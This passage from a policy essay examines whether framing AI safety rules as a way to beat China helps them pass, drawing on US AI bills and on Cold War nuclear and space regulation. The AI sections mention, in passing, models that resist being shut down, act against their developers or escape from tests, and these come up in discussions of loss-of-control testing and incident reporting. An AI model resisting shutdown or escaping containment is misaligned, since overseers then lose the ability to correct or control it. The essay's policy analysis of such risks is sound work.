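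Ma speaks through state media, but he has found the weakest step in Amodei's argument, which is that someone has to give up part of the lead to slow down. The United States has had both chip controls and a lead for years, and its companies kept developing models as fast as they could. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei himself said that American companies could not slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). When Trump postponed his order on model reviews in May, he said that America was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that’s going to get in the way of that lead", as quoted by Carnegie Endowment (2026). A longer lead would give such a president more to protect. Amodei's argument works only on politicians who think they can give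 up some of the lead, and nobody has said how many months ahead the country would have to be for them to think so.

### The bills

Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a safety bill, on 19 December of that year. Its opening section, which doesn't name China, says that the government should address extreme risks from AI while making sure that American companies keep "an advantage over foreign adversaries".

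The duties were stricter than the title suggests. The bill covered general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models of that size designed for subjects such as biology or cyberattacks:

- Before release, developers would have to run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and send it the results.
- They would have to follow compulsory standards for testing models during development and for protecting their weights from theft.
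- Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to identify their foreign customers, and owners of the largest data centres would have to report where they were.
- The new office could review a model within 90 days and forbid its release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough.

A company that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could go to prison for up to ten years. The "dominance" bill had a federal official judge a model's risk, whereas California's SB 1047 left that to the developer. The bill's 90-day review was as long as the one in the order Trump put off in May 2026, and a model that failed could face a second 90-day review. The bill does not explicitly require developers to wait for a review to finish, but the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation.

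The bill also shows how an appeal to national security can narrow a safety law. It covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and forbade the office to require evaluations for anything else. Officials could have checked whether a model would help a terrorist, but not whether it would resist being shut down. Senator Maggie Hassan's announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described the office's work partly as defending models against misuse by foreign adversaries, which does not cover a model that acts against its own developer.

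The bill would have applied to any large model that people in the United States could use, including Chinese ones. That would have answered the complaint that safety laws burden only American companies, though the office would have struggled to stop people from downloading a Chinese open-weight model.

AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee two weeks before the Congress ended, so it never had a realistic chance of a vote. Its failure is almost no evidence of whether the appeal to dominance works.

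Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would examine misuse and also loss of control, which the "dominance" bill left out. The senators presented their bill mainly as protection for the public. It had not become law by early December 2026 and will lapse with the current Congress in January.

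Laboratory security should be the easiest duty to defend as a way to beat China. *A Playbook for AI Policy*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, calls for the government to support American laboratories and remove regulatory bottlenecks, but also to stop AI companies from compromising national security. Yet companies never had to comply with the security duties in SB 1047, the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule or the 2024 Senate bill. Each duty was part of a larger package that had other opponents, so a separate bill on laboratory security would be a fairer test of support for the duty.

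Companies have mostly dealt with the copying of their models on their own. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf. A legal ban on unauthorised distillation would protect companies that do less, but a Chinese laboratory could ignore it as long as it could get access to the models through resellers. Trivium China Podcast reports that China now calls bans on distillation an unfair trading practice.

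### What the appeal to winning concedes

Some critics of describing AI as a race think that safety advocates should not do it at all. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the description could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely, even if nobody was seriously racing. A safety bill promoted as a way to achieve dominance also describes AI as a race. Once its sponsors have agreed that keeping the lead is the priority, an opponent can ask how many weeks of delay each duty will cause and propose removing the slowest ones, which may be the ones that matter most. Arbel and Tokson also reject the premise, arguing that the idea of a race America must win at all costs is "fundamentally flawed" as a description and wrong as a guide to policy.

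Presenting safety rules as a way to win also encourages secrecy. If the main danger is that China learns from American laboratories, a published safety report looks like a leak. California's SB 53 depends on publication, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a plan they have not seen. To cooperate, governments also need to share testing methods and warnings. Beijing has noticed how Americans justify their proposals. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, told the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

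Supporters reply that the appeal to winning gets votes that nothing else would. It is certainly popular in the Senate. At a Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI, and there was support from both parties for keeping the lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Republicans and Democrats have also worked together on chip restrictions, which cost American companies far more than filing an incident report would.

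But the reply is overstated. Arguments about child safety and states' rights helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, and three states have passed laws on frontier AI. Congress has yet to pass a safety duty for frontier developers, whatever the argument for it. The appeal to competition is probably most useful with Republican senators, whose votes a federal law needs. Voters seem to need it less, since in polls more of them choose strict rules than choose the lead over China.

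Another problem with presenting safety rules as ways to win is that people also use the need to win to argue for conflicting policies, so a senator who accepts that America must win has not yet agreed to any particular rule. In his Senate testimony in December, Jensen Huang used the need to win to argue for selling chips widely, as long as Americans got the best ones first. He also defended open models as important to "America’s freedom to innovate". Others demand laboratory security so that America can win, but a law to protect model weights from Chinese spies achieves little for a model whose developer publishes the weights. Within five weeks in 2026, the Washington Examiner ran one article that used the race to argue for keeping chips from China and another, *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026), that used it to argue against giving up foreign customers.

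### Which duties it can support

Laboratory security rules are the easiest to present as a way to win, because they protect the US lead directly and take little time from research. Tests for misuse can also be presented this way if they have a deadline. A senator can easily explain why the government should know whether a new model would help China attack a power station. Tests for loss of control are harder to justify this way, as their omission from the 2024 bill suggests, although the Hugging Face attack gives sponsors an American example of what can go wrong.

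Requiring companies to report incidents to the government can be presented as a way to win the competition. Officials need to know when someone has stolen a model or when a model has escaped from a test, and reporting this doesn't delay AI development. Publishing the reports needs a different justification, such as the public's right to know about dangers, because China can read them too.

Limits on training are the hardest safety rules to present as a way to win the competition. A sponsor would have to persuade colleagues that America can safely give up part of its lead, or that chip controls will slow China by as much as the limit slows America. The estimates behind the second claim are rough, and the controls may not last. If Congress had limited American training before the 2025 magnet deal, expecting China to stay short of chips, the limit would have remained in force after the president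 traded the chips away.

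## Nuclear safety regulation in the United States during the Cold War

From 1954, an American company needed a federal permit to build a nuclear power reactor and a licence to run it. Congress imposed these requirements while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union in both power stations and bombs, and it did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same. The government's own weapons plants had no outside safety regulator for most of the Cold War, and some badly contaminated the land and water around them.

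### From government monopoly to private licences

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. The Act made reactors and their fuel a government monopoly, put weapons and secrecy first, and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body, to run the whole programme. Private companies could not own reactors or see most of the data they needed to design them.

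Eight years later the same rivalry led Congress to end the monopoly. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the hurry mostly to a fear of losing American leadership, since the country had no immediate need for nuclear electricity. British progress worried officials, and a possible Soviet lead worried them more. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would move towards the Soviet Union if it won. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors, gave them access to much of the secret data, and made the AEC responsible for encouraging them.

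The 1954 act also required companies to get licences, which caused little argument. Companies had little reason to resist, because a licence let them do something the law had previously forbidden. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reports that a congressional lawyer copied the licensing provisions almost word for word from a 1934 law on communications, and that legislators hardly discussed the dangers of reactors. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that heavy regulation need not stop the industry from growing if the rules were clear.

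Licensing had two steps. AEC staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed each application. A company first described its reactor and site, and the AEC issued a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run there without undue risk to the public. Once the company had built the plant, the AEC checked it and decided whether the company could load fuel. Companies could therefore start building before anyone had answered every safety question. AEC officials knew this was debatable, but they saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly.

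The commissioners who granted licences were also responsible for making bombs and promoting nuclear power. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) calls this combination of promotion and regulation a fundamental flaw. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, feared in 1955 that the industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". He and his colleagues also knew that a bad accident could set the industry back for years. But they were more confident that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

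### A race used to ask for public money

In 1956 two Democrats, Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee and Representative Chet Holifield of California, introduced a bill that would have made the AEC build six experimental power reactors, each of a different design. Their supporters said the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Gore described "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". AEC chairman Lewis Strauss and the Eisenhower administration replied that private companies were already making good progress.

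The Senate passed the Gore-Holifield bill on 12 July. Twelve days later the House sent it back to committee by 203 votes to 191, which killed it. Most Republicans wanted private companies to do the work, and Democrats from coal states opposed nuclear power altogether. Eisenhower said privately that he would have vetoed the bill. The race argument therefore failed to overcome coal industry interests and a preference for private enterprise.

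Gore and Holifield used the argument to ask for public spending, not for weaker safety rules. Holifield wanted the first reactors on isolated government sites because he thought it too early to put them near cities. He was one of the strongest advocates of a faster programme and one of the AEC's harshest critics on safety.

### Fermi 1

In January 1956 a group of companies led by the utility Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor, later called Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type designed to make at least as much nuclear fuel as it uses. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. Part of the core of the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho had melted during a test in November 1955.

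On 6 June the safety committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that Fermi 1 could run at that site without danger to the public. One worry was how the chain reaction would respond as the core heated up. In a safe design it slows down, which helps to correct mistakes, but in the Idaho reactor it had sometimes sped up, and nobody had clearly established why. The committee also feared that a melted core could gather into a new critical mass, restart the chain reaction and break through the containment building. A larger experimental breeder could have provided some answers, but the AEC did not expect to start it until 1959, and it would produce only 15 megawatts of electricity, compared with Fermi 1's 100.

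Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, expected further experiments to resolve these known problems. He was more troubled by the lack of a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, some of them from matters of "apparently trivial detail".

Congress was pushing for faster construction. On 28 June Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, complained to Strauss that the country might be losing its lead and that the Detroit group seemed in no hurry to build. Strauss answered that the group would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend. His agency, the AEC, had not yet decided whether to permit the reactor. The next day, Murray read the safety committee's conclusions to Cannon's subcommittee. When the governor of Michigan asked for the full letter, the AEC refused, saying it was an internal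 document, although an AEC official had already given the company a copy.

The company promised more tests, AEC staff recommended a permit, and the commissioners approved it in early August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that "we would not ordinarily issue a construction permit" with so many questions open, but he thought waiting might delay a very important programme. Murray, who had warned of the nuclear power race three years earlier, voted against it.

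In the reasons that Mazuzan and Walker quote from that meeting, no one mentions the Soviet Union. But Strauss had used Fermi 1 to answer a charge that America was losing its lead, so the fear of falling behind gave the AEC a reason to approve the reactor quickly. That fear probably made the commissioners apply their own rule more leniently. They kept the rule, though, and the company still had to prove that the reactor was safe before it could run.

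Three unions with members in the area challenged the permit. The AEC confirmed it in 1959 after hearings, and a federal appeals court set it aside in 1960. According to *Atomic Energy Law*, a case note in the *Michigan Law Review*, the court reasoned that the AEC had to make the same safety findings before construction as before operation, and that the 1954 act did not authorize a reactor so close to a large city.

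The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 12 June 1961 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. The majority relied on the second step of licensing, in which the AEC would review the finished plant, and would not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers at that stage. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that the act treated a construction permit as a licence and had no separate safety standard for it. The majority's reading let companies start building sooner, but it meant that the AEC would make its most important decision after a company had spent its money, when a refusal would be hardest.

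Fermi 1 started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, though the accident did not harm the public. Designers had added the zirconium late in the project as a safety precaution. Brooks had warned about this kind of surprise.

### What the Price-Anderson Act gave industry

Companies also wanted protection against the cost of an accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other industry could get, but too little for a disaster. McCune told Congress that without government help General Electric would stop work on the Dresden power station in Illinois. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover, for a total of $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson, one of its sponsors, chose the government's share rather arbitrarily, because nobody had a reliable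 way to estimate the damage. Holifield had objected that an earlier version would encourage companies to take undue risks with public safety.

The insurance bill was meant mainly to speed up the industry, partly for the sake of American leadership, but Anderson was angry about Fermi 1 and used it to tighten licensing. The act gave the safety committee permanent legal status, made its reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because it did not want to lose the insurance.

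### How the rules tightened

In the late 1960s electricity companies ordered dozens of reactors, many far larger than any then in operation. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by about 50%, so each employee had nearly five times as much to do. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

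A court then added to the AEC's duties. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss environmental questions at a hearing only if someone raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's interpretation of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, and his colleagues decided not to appeal, despite protests from companies that expected long delays. Schlesinger told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight political battles on the industry's behalf.

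Meanwhile, experiments had cast doubt on emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. In tests on a simulated core nine inches long, steam pressure kept the water out, and about 90% of it escaped through the break. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, whose core is 12 feet long, but nobody had predicted the result. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower power.

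The secrecy damaged the AEC more than the tests did. Critics demanded a halt to licensing, and some of the AEC's own scientists doubted the interim rules. Public hearings began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim rules.

By then critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving its regulatory work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its research and development work to another. The industry also had reasons to support the change. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency, partly because he hoped it would approve plants faster.

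Walker and Wellock describe objections to the new rules based on delays, costs and power shortages, but none based on competition with the Soviet Union. Their history is short, and they worked for the NRC, so they may have left out some speeches that made this argument. But it cannot have been prominent. Reactors had become a commercial product that competed with coal, and the energy crisis gave their supporters a better reason for haste than Soviet progress did.

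Pressure to license faster has since returned. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* reports that President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules in May 2025 and dismissed one of its commissioners a month later, the first such dismissal in the agency's history. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes the aims as speed, efficiency and consistency, and warns against weakening public confidence in the NRC's independence.

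### The weapons plants

The 1954 act's licensing system did not cover the AEC's own weapons plants. The AEC set their safety standards, inspected them itself and kept much of the information secret. In 1974 the plants went to the research and development agency, and in 1977 to the Department of Energy, so the NRC never regulated them.

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for bombs. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, its operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine so that the military could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The public learned of this only in 1986. By comparison, Walker and Wellock report that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, which melted about half of a reactor's core, released less than 20 curies of the same kind of iodine. Hanford also has 177 underground tanks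 of radioactive waste, and dozens have leaked.

At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, workers used mercury to prepare lithium for hydrogen bombs. In 1983 the Department of Energy disclosed that it could not account for about two million pounds of mercury, some of which had polluted a nearby creek. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) sued the energy secretary, Donald Hodel. The department argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant from the federal hazardous waste law. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal court in Tennessee disagreed. The waste law already let the president exempt a federal site if doing so was in the country's paramount interest, so the government could still protect essential military work.

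The court's decision allowed outside regulation of the plants' chemical waste, but regulators still struggled to punish violations. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past violations at its Fernald uranium plant. Congress responded that October, ten months after the Soviet Union broke up, by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which allowed such fines.

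The Cold War explains only part of this damage. Private factories also dumped chemicals with few restrictions in the 1950s, and Congress did not pass the hazardous waste law until 1976. The weapons plants' special treatment on chemicals therefore lasted eight years before the court rejected it. Their special treatment on radiation lasted much longer, because private reactors needed licences from 1954 and the weapons plants never did.

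### Locks on warheads

The government did adopt some strict safety rules for the weapons themselves. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a crew could not arm one without a code. Some of these weapons were on allied aircraft, and members of Congress who had inspected them in 1960 worried that a few American guards could not prevent theft or unauthorised use.

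The armed forces had their own reasons to accept the locks. An unauthorised launch could start a war that nobody in Washington had chosen, and a stolen bomb was of no use to them. Some officers still feared that codes would delay a response to an attack, and the Navy's missile submarines went without such locks for the rest of the Cold War. The locks show that a government can accept some loss of speed in the most dangerous part of a rivalry when the precaution also gives it more control. But Kennedy's order was not a binding rule, because a later president could have cancelled it and no court or outside inspector enforced it.

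### How far the rivalry explains the difference

In the 1970s, Cold War rivalry seems to have shielded weapons plants from outside regulation but largely left civil regulation alone. Lawmakers and courts tightened the rules for civil reactors while the weapons plants still supervised themselves. In the 1950s, however, civil reactors were also part of the contest for prestige, and the Fermi 1 permit suggests that the pressure to keep up weakened their regulation.

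National security arguments also gave the plants less protection from regulation than it appears. The court decided *LEAF v. Hodel* in April 1984, when relations with Moscow were very bad. The case followed the mercury disclosure, which suggests that secrecy had protected the plants as much as national security arguments had.

Ownership also mattered, because a private reactor had neighbours, unions and state officials who could find out about it and go to court. The government owned the weapons plants and controlled information about them, and it resisted paying fines to states even at sites that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The plants most closely tied to the Cold War rivalry were also secret and government-owned, so their history cannot show whether rivalry, secrecy or ownership mattered most. But rivalry was a large part of the reason for the secrecy, so it deserves some of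 the blame even if nobody openly cited it to oppose a safety rule.

### Comparisons with AI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, comparing AI to nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power. The comparison concerns money and urgency, but the history of the weapons plants suggests that a secret government programme might also supervise its own safety, and that outsiders might learn of its accidents decades later. The comparison is limited because private companies build today's leading models and sell access to the public, which makes some of their failures easier to see.

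The American record partly supports the claim in *Regulate or Compete?* that regulation preserves public support for a technology. After Three Mile Island, one survey found for the first time that more people opposed new reactors than favoured them. But companies had stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before the accident, so lost public support cannot explain the whole decline. Regulation preserves support only if people believe the regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission had lost much of the public's trust by 1971, without a major accident, because people thought it was hiding problems to protect the industry.

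A licence for AI developers would also meet more resistance than the reactor licence did in 1954. Reactor companies accepted licensing as part of a law that gave them access to a technology that had been forbidden to them. AI companies already train and sell their models without a licence, so they would be giving up a freedom.

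## Space safety rules from the Cold War to commercial launch

From 1950 the US Air Force could destroy any rocket launched from Cape Canaveral that strayed from its planned path, and it kept that power throughout the race with the Soviet Union. Haste did more damage inside the spacecraft, where three astronauts died in a fire in 1967 while NASA was trying to reach the Moon by the end of the decade. Foreign rivalry had less influence on most later rules for private space companies, except in 1998, when fear of China led Congress to treat commercial satellites as weapons.

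### Destroying a rocket in flight

Range safety, the protection of people near a launch site and under a rocket's path, began with two accidents in May 1947. The Army was testing German V-2 rockets at White Sands, New Mexico, when one landed three miles from the town of Alamogordo. Two weeks later another crossed into Mexico and landed four miles from the centre of Ciudad Juárez, leaving a crater 24 feet deep. Nobody in Juárez was hurt. Time's *Safety Man* recounts that the commanders then told Herbert Karsch, the flight safety officer, to find a way to control stray rockets. He posted observers with telescopes and used a radio signal to cut off a rocket's fuel.

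At Cape Canaveral, a computer used tracking data to calculate where a rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. The range safety officer compared this point with "destruct lines" on either side of the planned route. If the point crossed a line, he sent two signals, according to Apollo Explorer's copy of *Moonport*, an official NASA history. The first shut down the engines and armed explosives on board. The second set off the explosives, bursting the fuel tanks so that the fuel burned up before the rocket hit the ground.

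The destruct system could fail. In December 1956, a Snark cruise missile did not respond to any destruct signal and was last seen off Venezuela, heading for Brazil. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004), a drop in voltage had stopped the destruct system from switching to its emergency battery. The Air Force gave later Snarks a second power supply.

In January 1963, NASA's head, James Webb, and the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, confirmed in an agreement that the Air Force could require destruct systems on NASA's rockets. The people trying to meet the Moon deadline therefore could not overrule the Air Force officer at the destruct console.

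NASA did win one exception. In March 1962 its engineers asked to leave explosives off the Apollo spacecraft because they did not want astronauts to carry them to the Moon. The Air Force threatened to severely restrict Apollo flights. NASA later added that a 120-pound destruct system would require 1,700 pounds of extra thrust, and in September 1964 the Air Force gave way. The rocket stages below the spacecraft kept their explosives. NASA's objections concerned weight and the astronauts' safety, and the dispute lasted two and a half years, so the Air Force does not seem to have hurried out of fear of the Soviet Union.

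The pressure for speed did not override range safety, mainly because the rule took so little time to follow. Engineers had to fit the equipment and calculate the route, but the rule did not affect a rocket that stayed on course. The rule also protected the space programme. *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (National Research Council, 2000) lists, among the reasons the rules developed, a growing concern that a serious accident involving the public would hold back important space programmes. Rivalry probably helped this rule a little, since a country in a hurry had a strong reason to avoid losing its launch site to public anger.

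By 2000, according to the council, no launch accident in the American space programme had killed or seriously injured a member of the public or a launch-site worker. NASA's *Deputy of the Range* describes how officers at the Cape illustrated the danger to visitors with a film of a Chinese rocket that broke up over a village and killed dozens of people.

Private launch companies later complained about the expense. Lockheed Martin had to address 10,778 requirements for its Atlas V rocket and put the cost of certification at $1.8 million. The council warned that companies could lose business to foreign competitors with cheaper safety systems. But its examples were mostly of duplication, such as $300,000 of tests on an antenna design that had flown for nearly 30 years. Competition was a good reason to cut duplicate tests, but it did not require accepting more danger to the public.

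### The Apollo fire

On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the first crewed Apollo flight on the launch pad. Their capsule was full of pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. A fire, probably started by an electrical spark, spread through about 70 pounds of netting, foam and Velcro. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died from toxic fumes. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel, so no fire crew was at the pad. The first firefighters arrived almost nine minutes after the alarm.

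In 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in orbit, President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing by the end of the decade. Critics blamed that deadline for the deaths in the Apollo 1 fire. Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson (1979) recount in *Chariots for Apollo* that NASA's review board found faults in design, manufacture and quality control, and concluded that the Apollo team had neglected mundane questions of crew safety. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences (1968), in *Apollo 204 Accident*, puts most of the blame on overconfidence after years of safe flights with pure oxygen. People can make such mistakes without being in a race, and even the slow hatch had been a safety measure, because engineers feared that a quick one might open in space.

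Webb gave better evidence of haste that November, when he told the committee that the redesigned capsule included some knowledge that NASA had before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". NASA's main contractor was also under pressure. According to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a NASA review in late 1965 had criticized the company for making too little progress. The deadline made NASA slower to correct what it knew was wrong, but it did not cause the fire by itself.

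Weeks before he died, Grissom said, "we hope if anything happens to us, it will not delay the program". The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968, almost 20 months late. In the meantime, NASA built a quick-opening hatch, strictly limited flammable material in the cabin, put firefighting and rescue equipment at the pad, and created a flight safety office independent of the managers responsible for the flights. The programme's estimated cost rose by $472 million, or about 2%.

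The United States still landed on the Moon first, in July 1969. It was partly lucky, because a Soviet cosmonaut died in April 1967 and the Soviet Union then stopped its own crewed flights for 18 months. Nobody in Washington could have counted on that when NASA halted crewed flights. The Senate committee wanted safety to come first "even at the expense of target dates", though it said missing the deadline would be regrettable. Two of its Republican members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, wrote that a landing in the 1970s "would in no way be a political or technical disaster".

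Congress required NASA to appoint an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel but did not give the agency an outside regulator. The panel could warn of hazards but could not stop a launch, so NASA remained the judge of its own safety. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly judged safety at its own weapons plants, but NASA's accidents were much harder to hide.

### Quarantine after the Moon

On 16 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 took off, NASA issued a regulation that let it quarantine anyone exposed to material from another world. Breaking quarantine could bring a $5,000 fine and a year in prison. Scientists thought it very unlikely that the Moon had microbes but could not rule it out, so NASA planned to isolate the crew for 21 days.

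The astronauts followed the rule. A NASA photograph shows them confined in a sealed trailer aboard their recovery ship. But containment had failed before they got there. Their capsule exchanged air with the atmosphere as it came down, and a swimmer opened the hatch at sea to pass in protective suits. If the men had brought back a dangerous microbe, it could have reached the Pacific.

A stricter procedure would have kept the crew sealed in the capsule until a crane lifted it aboard. NASA considered that too risky because the capsule was hot and rolling. The deadline probably also discouraged a redesign, but the crew's safety would have been a serious objection even without a race. NASA dropped the quarantine in 1971, after Apollo 14, because nobody had found any sign of life in the lunar samples.

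### From a treaty to a launch licence

On the morning of the Apollo fire, executives from NASA and its contractors watched the signing of the Outer Space Treaty at the White House. Article VI makes each country internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Companies need "authorization and continuing supervision" from their government.

The Outer Space Treaty's rule on private companies was a Cold War compromise. Soviet negotiators had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the Americans wanted to let companies in. They agreed that companies could operate in space if a government took responsibility for them. Rivalry helped to produce this duty, and because the duty bound both superpowers, neither could complain that it alone was holding back. But the treaty does not specify what a government must check, and it sets no penalty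 for failing to check.

In the United States, the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 turned the duty into a licensing system for launches. Two years earlier, a Texas company had needed approval from several agencies for a single private launch, including an arms export licence because its rocket would leave the country. The act put one department, Transportation, in charge, and its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now issues the licences. A company must show that its launch will not endanger the public or national security. The act set fines of up to $100,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

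The licence covers launches in the United States and launches abroad that an American company controls, so the company cannot avoid the rule by launching overseas. Companies had little reason to fight the act, because it replaced a confusing set of permissions with a single one and gave them access to spare government launch facilities. European competition strengthened the case for making private launches easier. As with the first reactor licences, the rule was part of a law that opened a new business.

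### The ban on rules for passengers

The licence protects people on the ground. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from regulating the safety of the people on board, except in special cases, such as when a design has already killed or seriously injured someone. Passengers sign a statement that they know the risks and that the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe. Congress wanted to let companies gain experience without regulation that might hold back the market, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

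Congress called this ban a "learning period", the phrase Ted Cruz used in 2025 for his proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The learning period was due to end in 2012, after eight years, but Congress has extended it several times, including in 2015, a year after a pilot died in a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. The latest extension, which Congress attached to the defence bill of December 2024, runs until 1 January 2028 and will bring the total to 23 years.

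The FAA told Congress in September 2023 that it and the industry were ready for a new safety system. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that RAND had also concluded that the ban should expire. Industry groups replied that companies still needed more shared knowledge and more progress on voluntary standards. They had some basis for this, since GAO, Congress's auditing agency, counted only 38 American commercial space operations with people aboard from 2018 to 2023. But 32 of them took place in the last three of those years, so the industry was learning quickly.

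The FAA estimated in 2023 that it would need about five years to write the rules. If it started when the ban ends in January 2028, it would finish around 2033, though preparatory work could shorten that.

Companies have kept this ban in place mainly by arguing that their industry is young, and they haven't needed to invoke a foreign rival. Rivalry may have helped slightly, since Congress put the 2015 extension in a law with "competitiveness" in its title. The ban is also easier to defend than a ban on AI safety rules would be, because a space passenger chooses the risk, while someone whose hospital loses power in an AI cyberattack does not.

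### Satellites treated as weapons

In 1995 and 1996 two Chinese rockets failed while carrying American-made satellites. The satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, took part in reviews of the failures, partly because an insurance broker demanded an explanation. Members of Congress feared that the companies had also helped China improve its missiles. In the 1998 defence bill, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules back to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

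ITAR made satellites subject to the American arms embargo on China. It also required American permission for sales to allies and for foreign satellites with controlled American parts. From 2002 the French company Alcatel advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which it said contained no such parts.

The American share of the satellite market fell, but estimates of the decline differ widely. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) cites a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory. The other figures come from the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000), which quotes a trade association, and from The Space Review and Breaking Defense.

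| Source | US share before the law took effect | US share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force study, cited by Hoffner | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
| Los Angeles Times | 75% | 45% (late 2000) |
| The Space Review | 83% | 50% |
| Breaking Defense | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) |

Hoffner makes a strong case that the law explains only part of the fall. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often at least three years after the customer ordered it. Much of the early decline therefore involved satellites that customers had bought before the law took effect in March 1999. The dot-com crash also bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar, and Europe and China were building up their own industries regardless of the law. By 2009 the American share was returning to its old level, and in 2013 it reached 69%, while ITAR still applied.

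The law did cost companies some sales. In the Air Force study, they reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 1% of American space revenue but 17% of foreign sales. These figures come from the companies themselves, which had an interest in looser rules. The recovery in market share may also hide some damage. Breaking Defense argues that the industry had come to depend on American military orders.

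In 2011 the State and Defense departments concluded in a preliminary report that most of these controls could be removed without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). Congress then allowed commercial satellites to return to the Commerce Department's rules, which happened in November 2014, but kept the ban on sales to China. Hoffner thinks keeping the ban made the reform politically possible.

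### Whether satellites are a guide to chips

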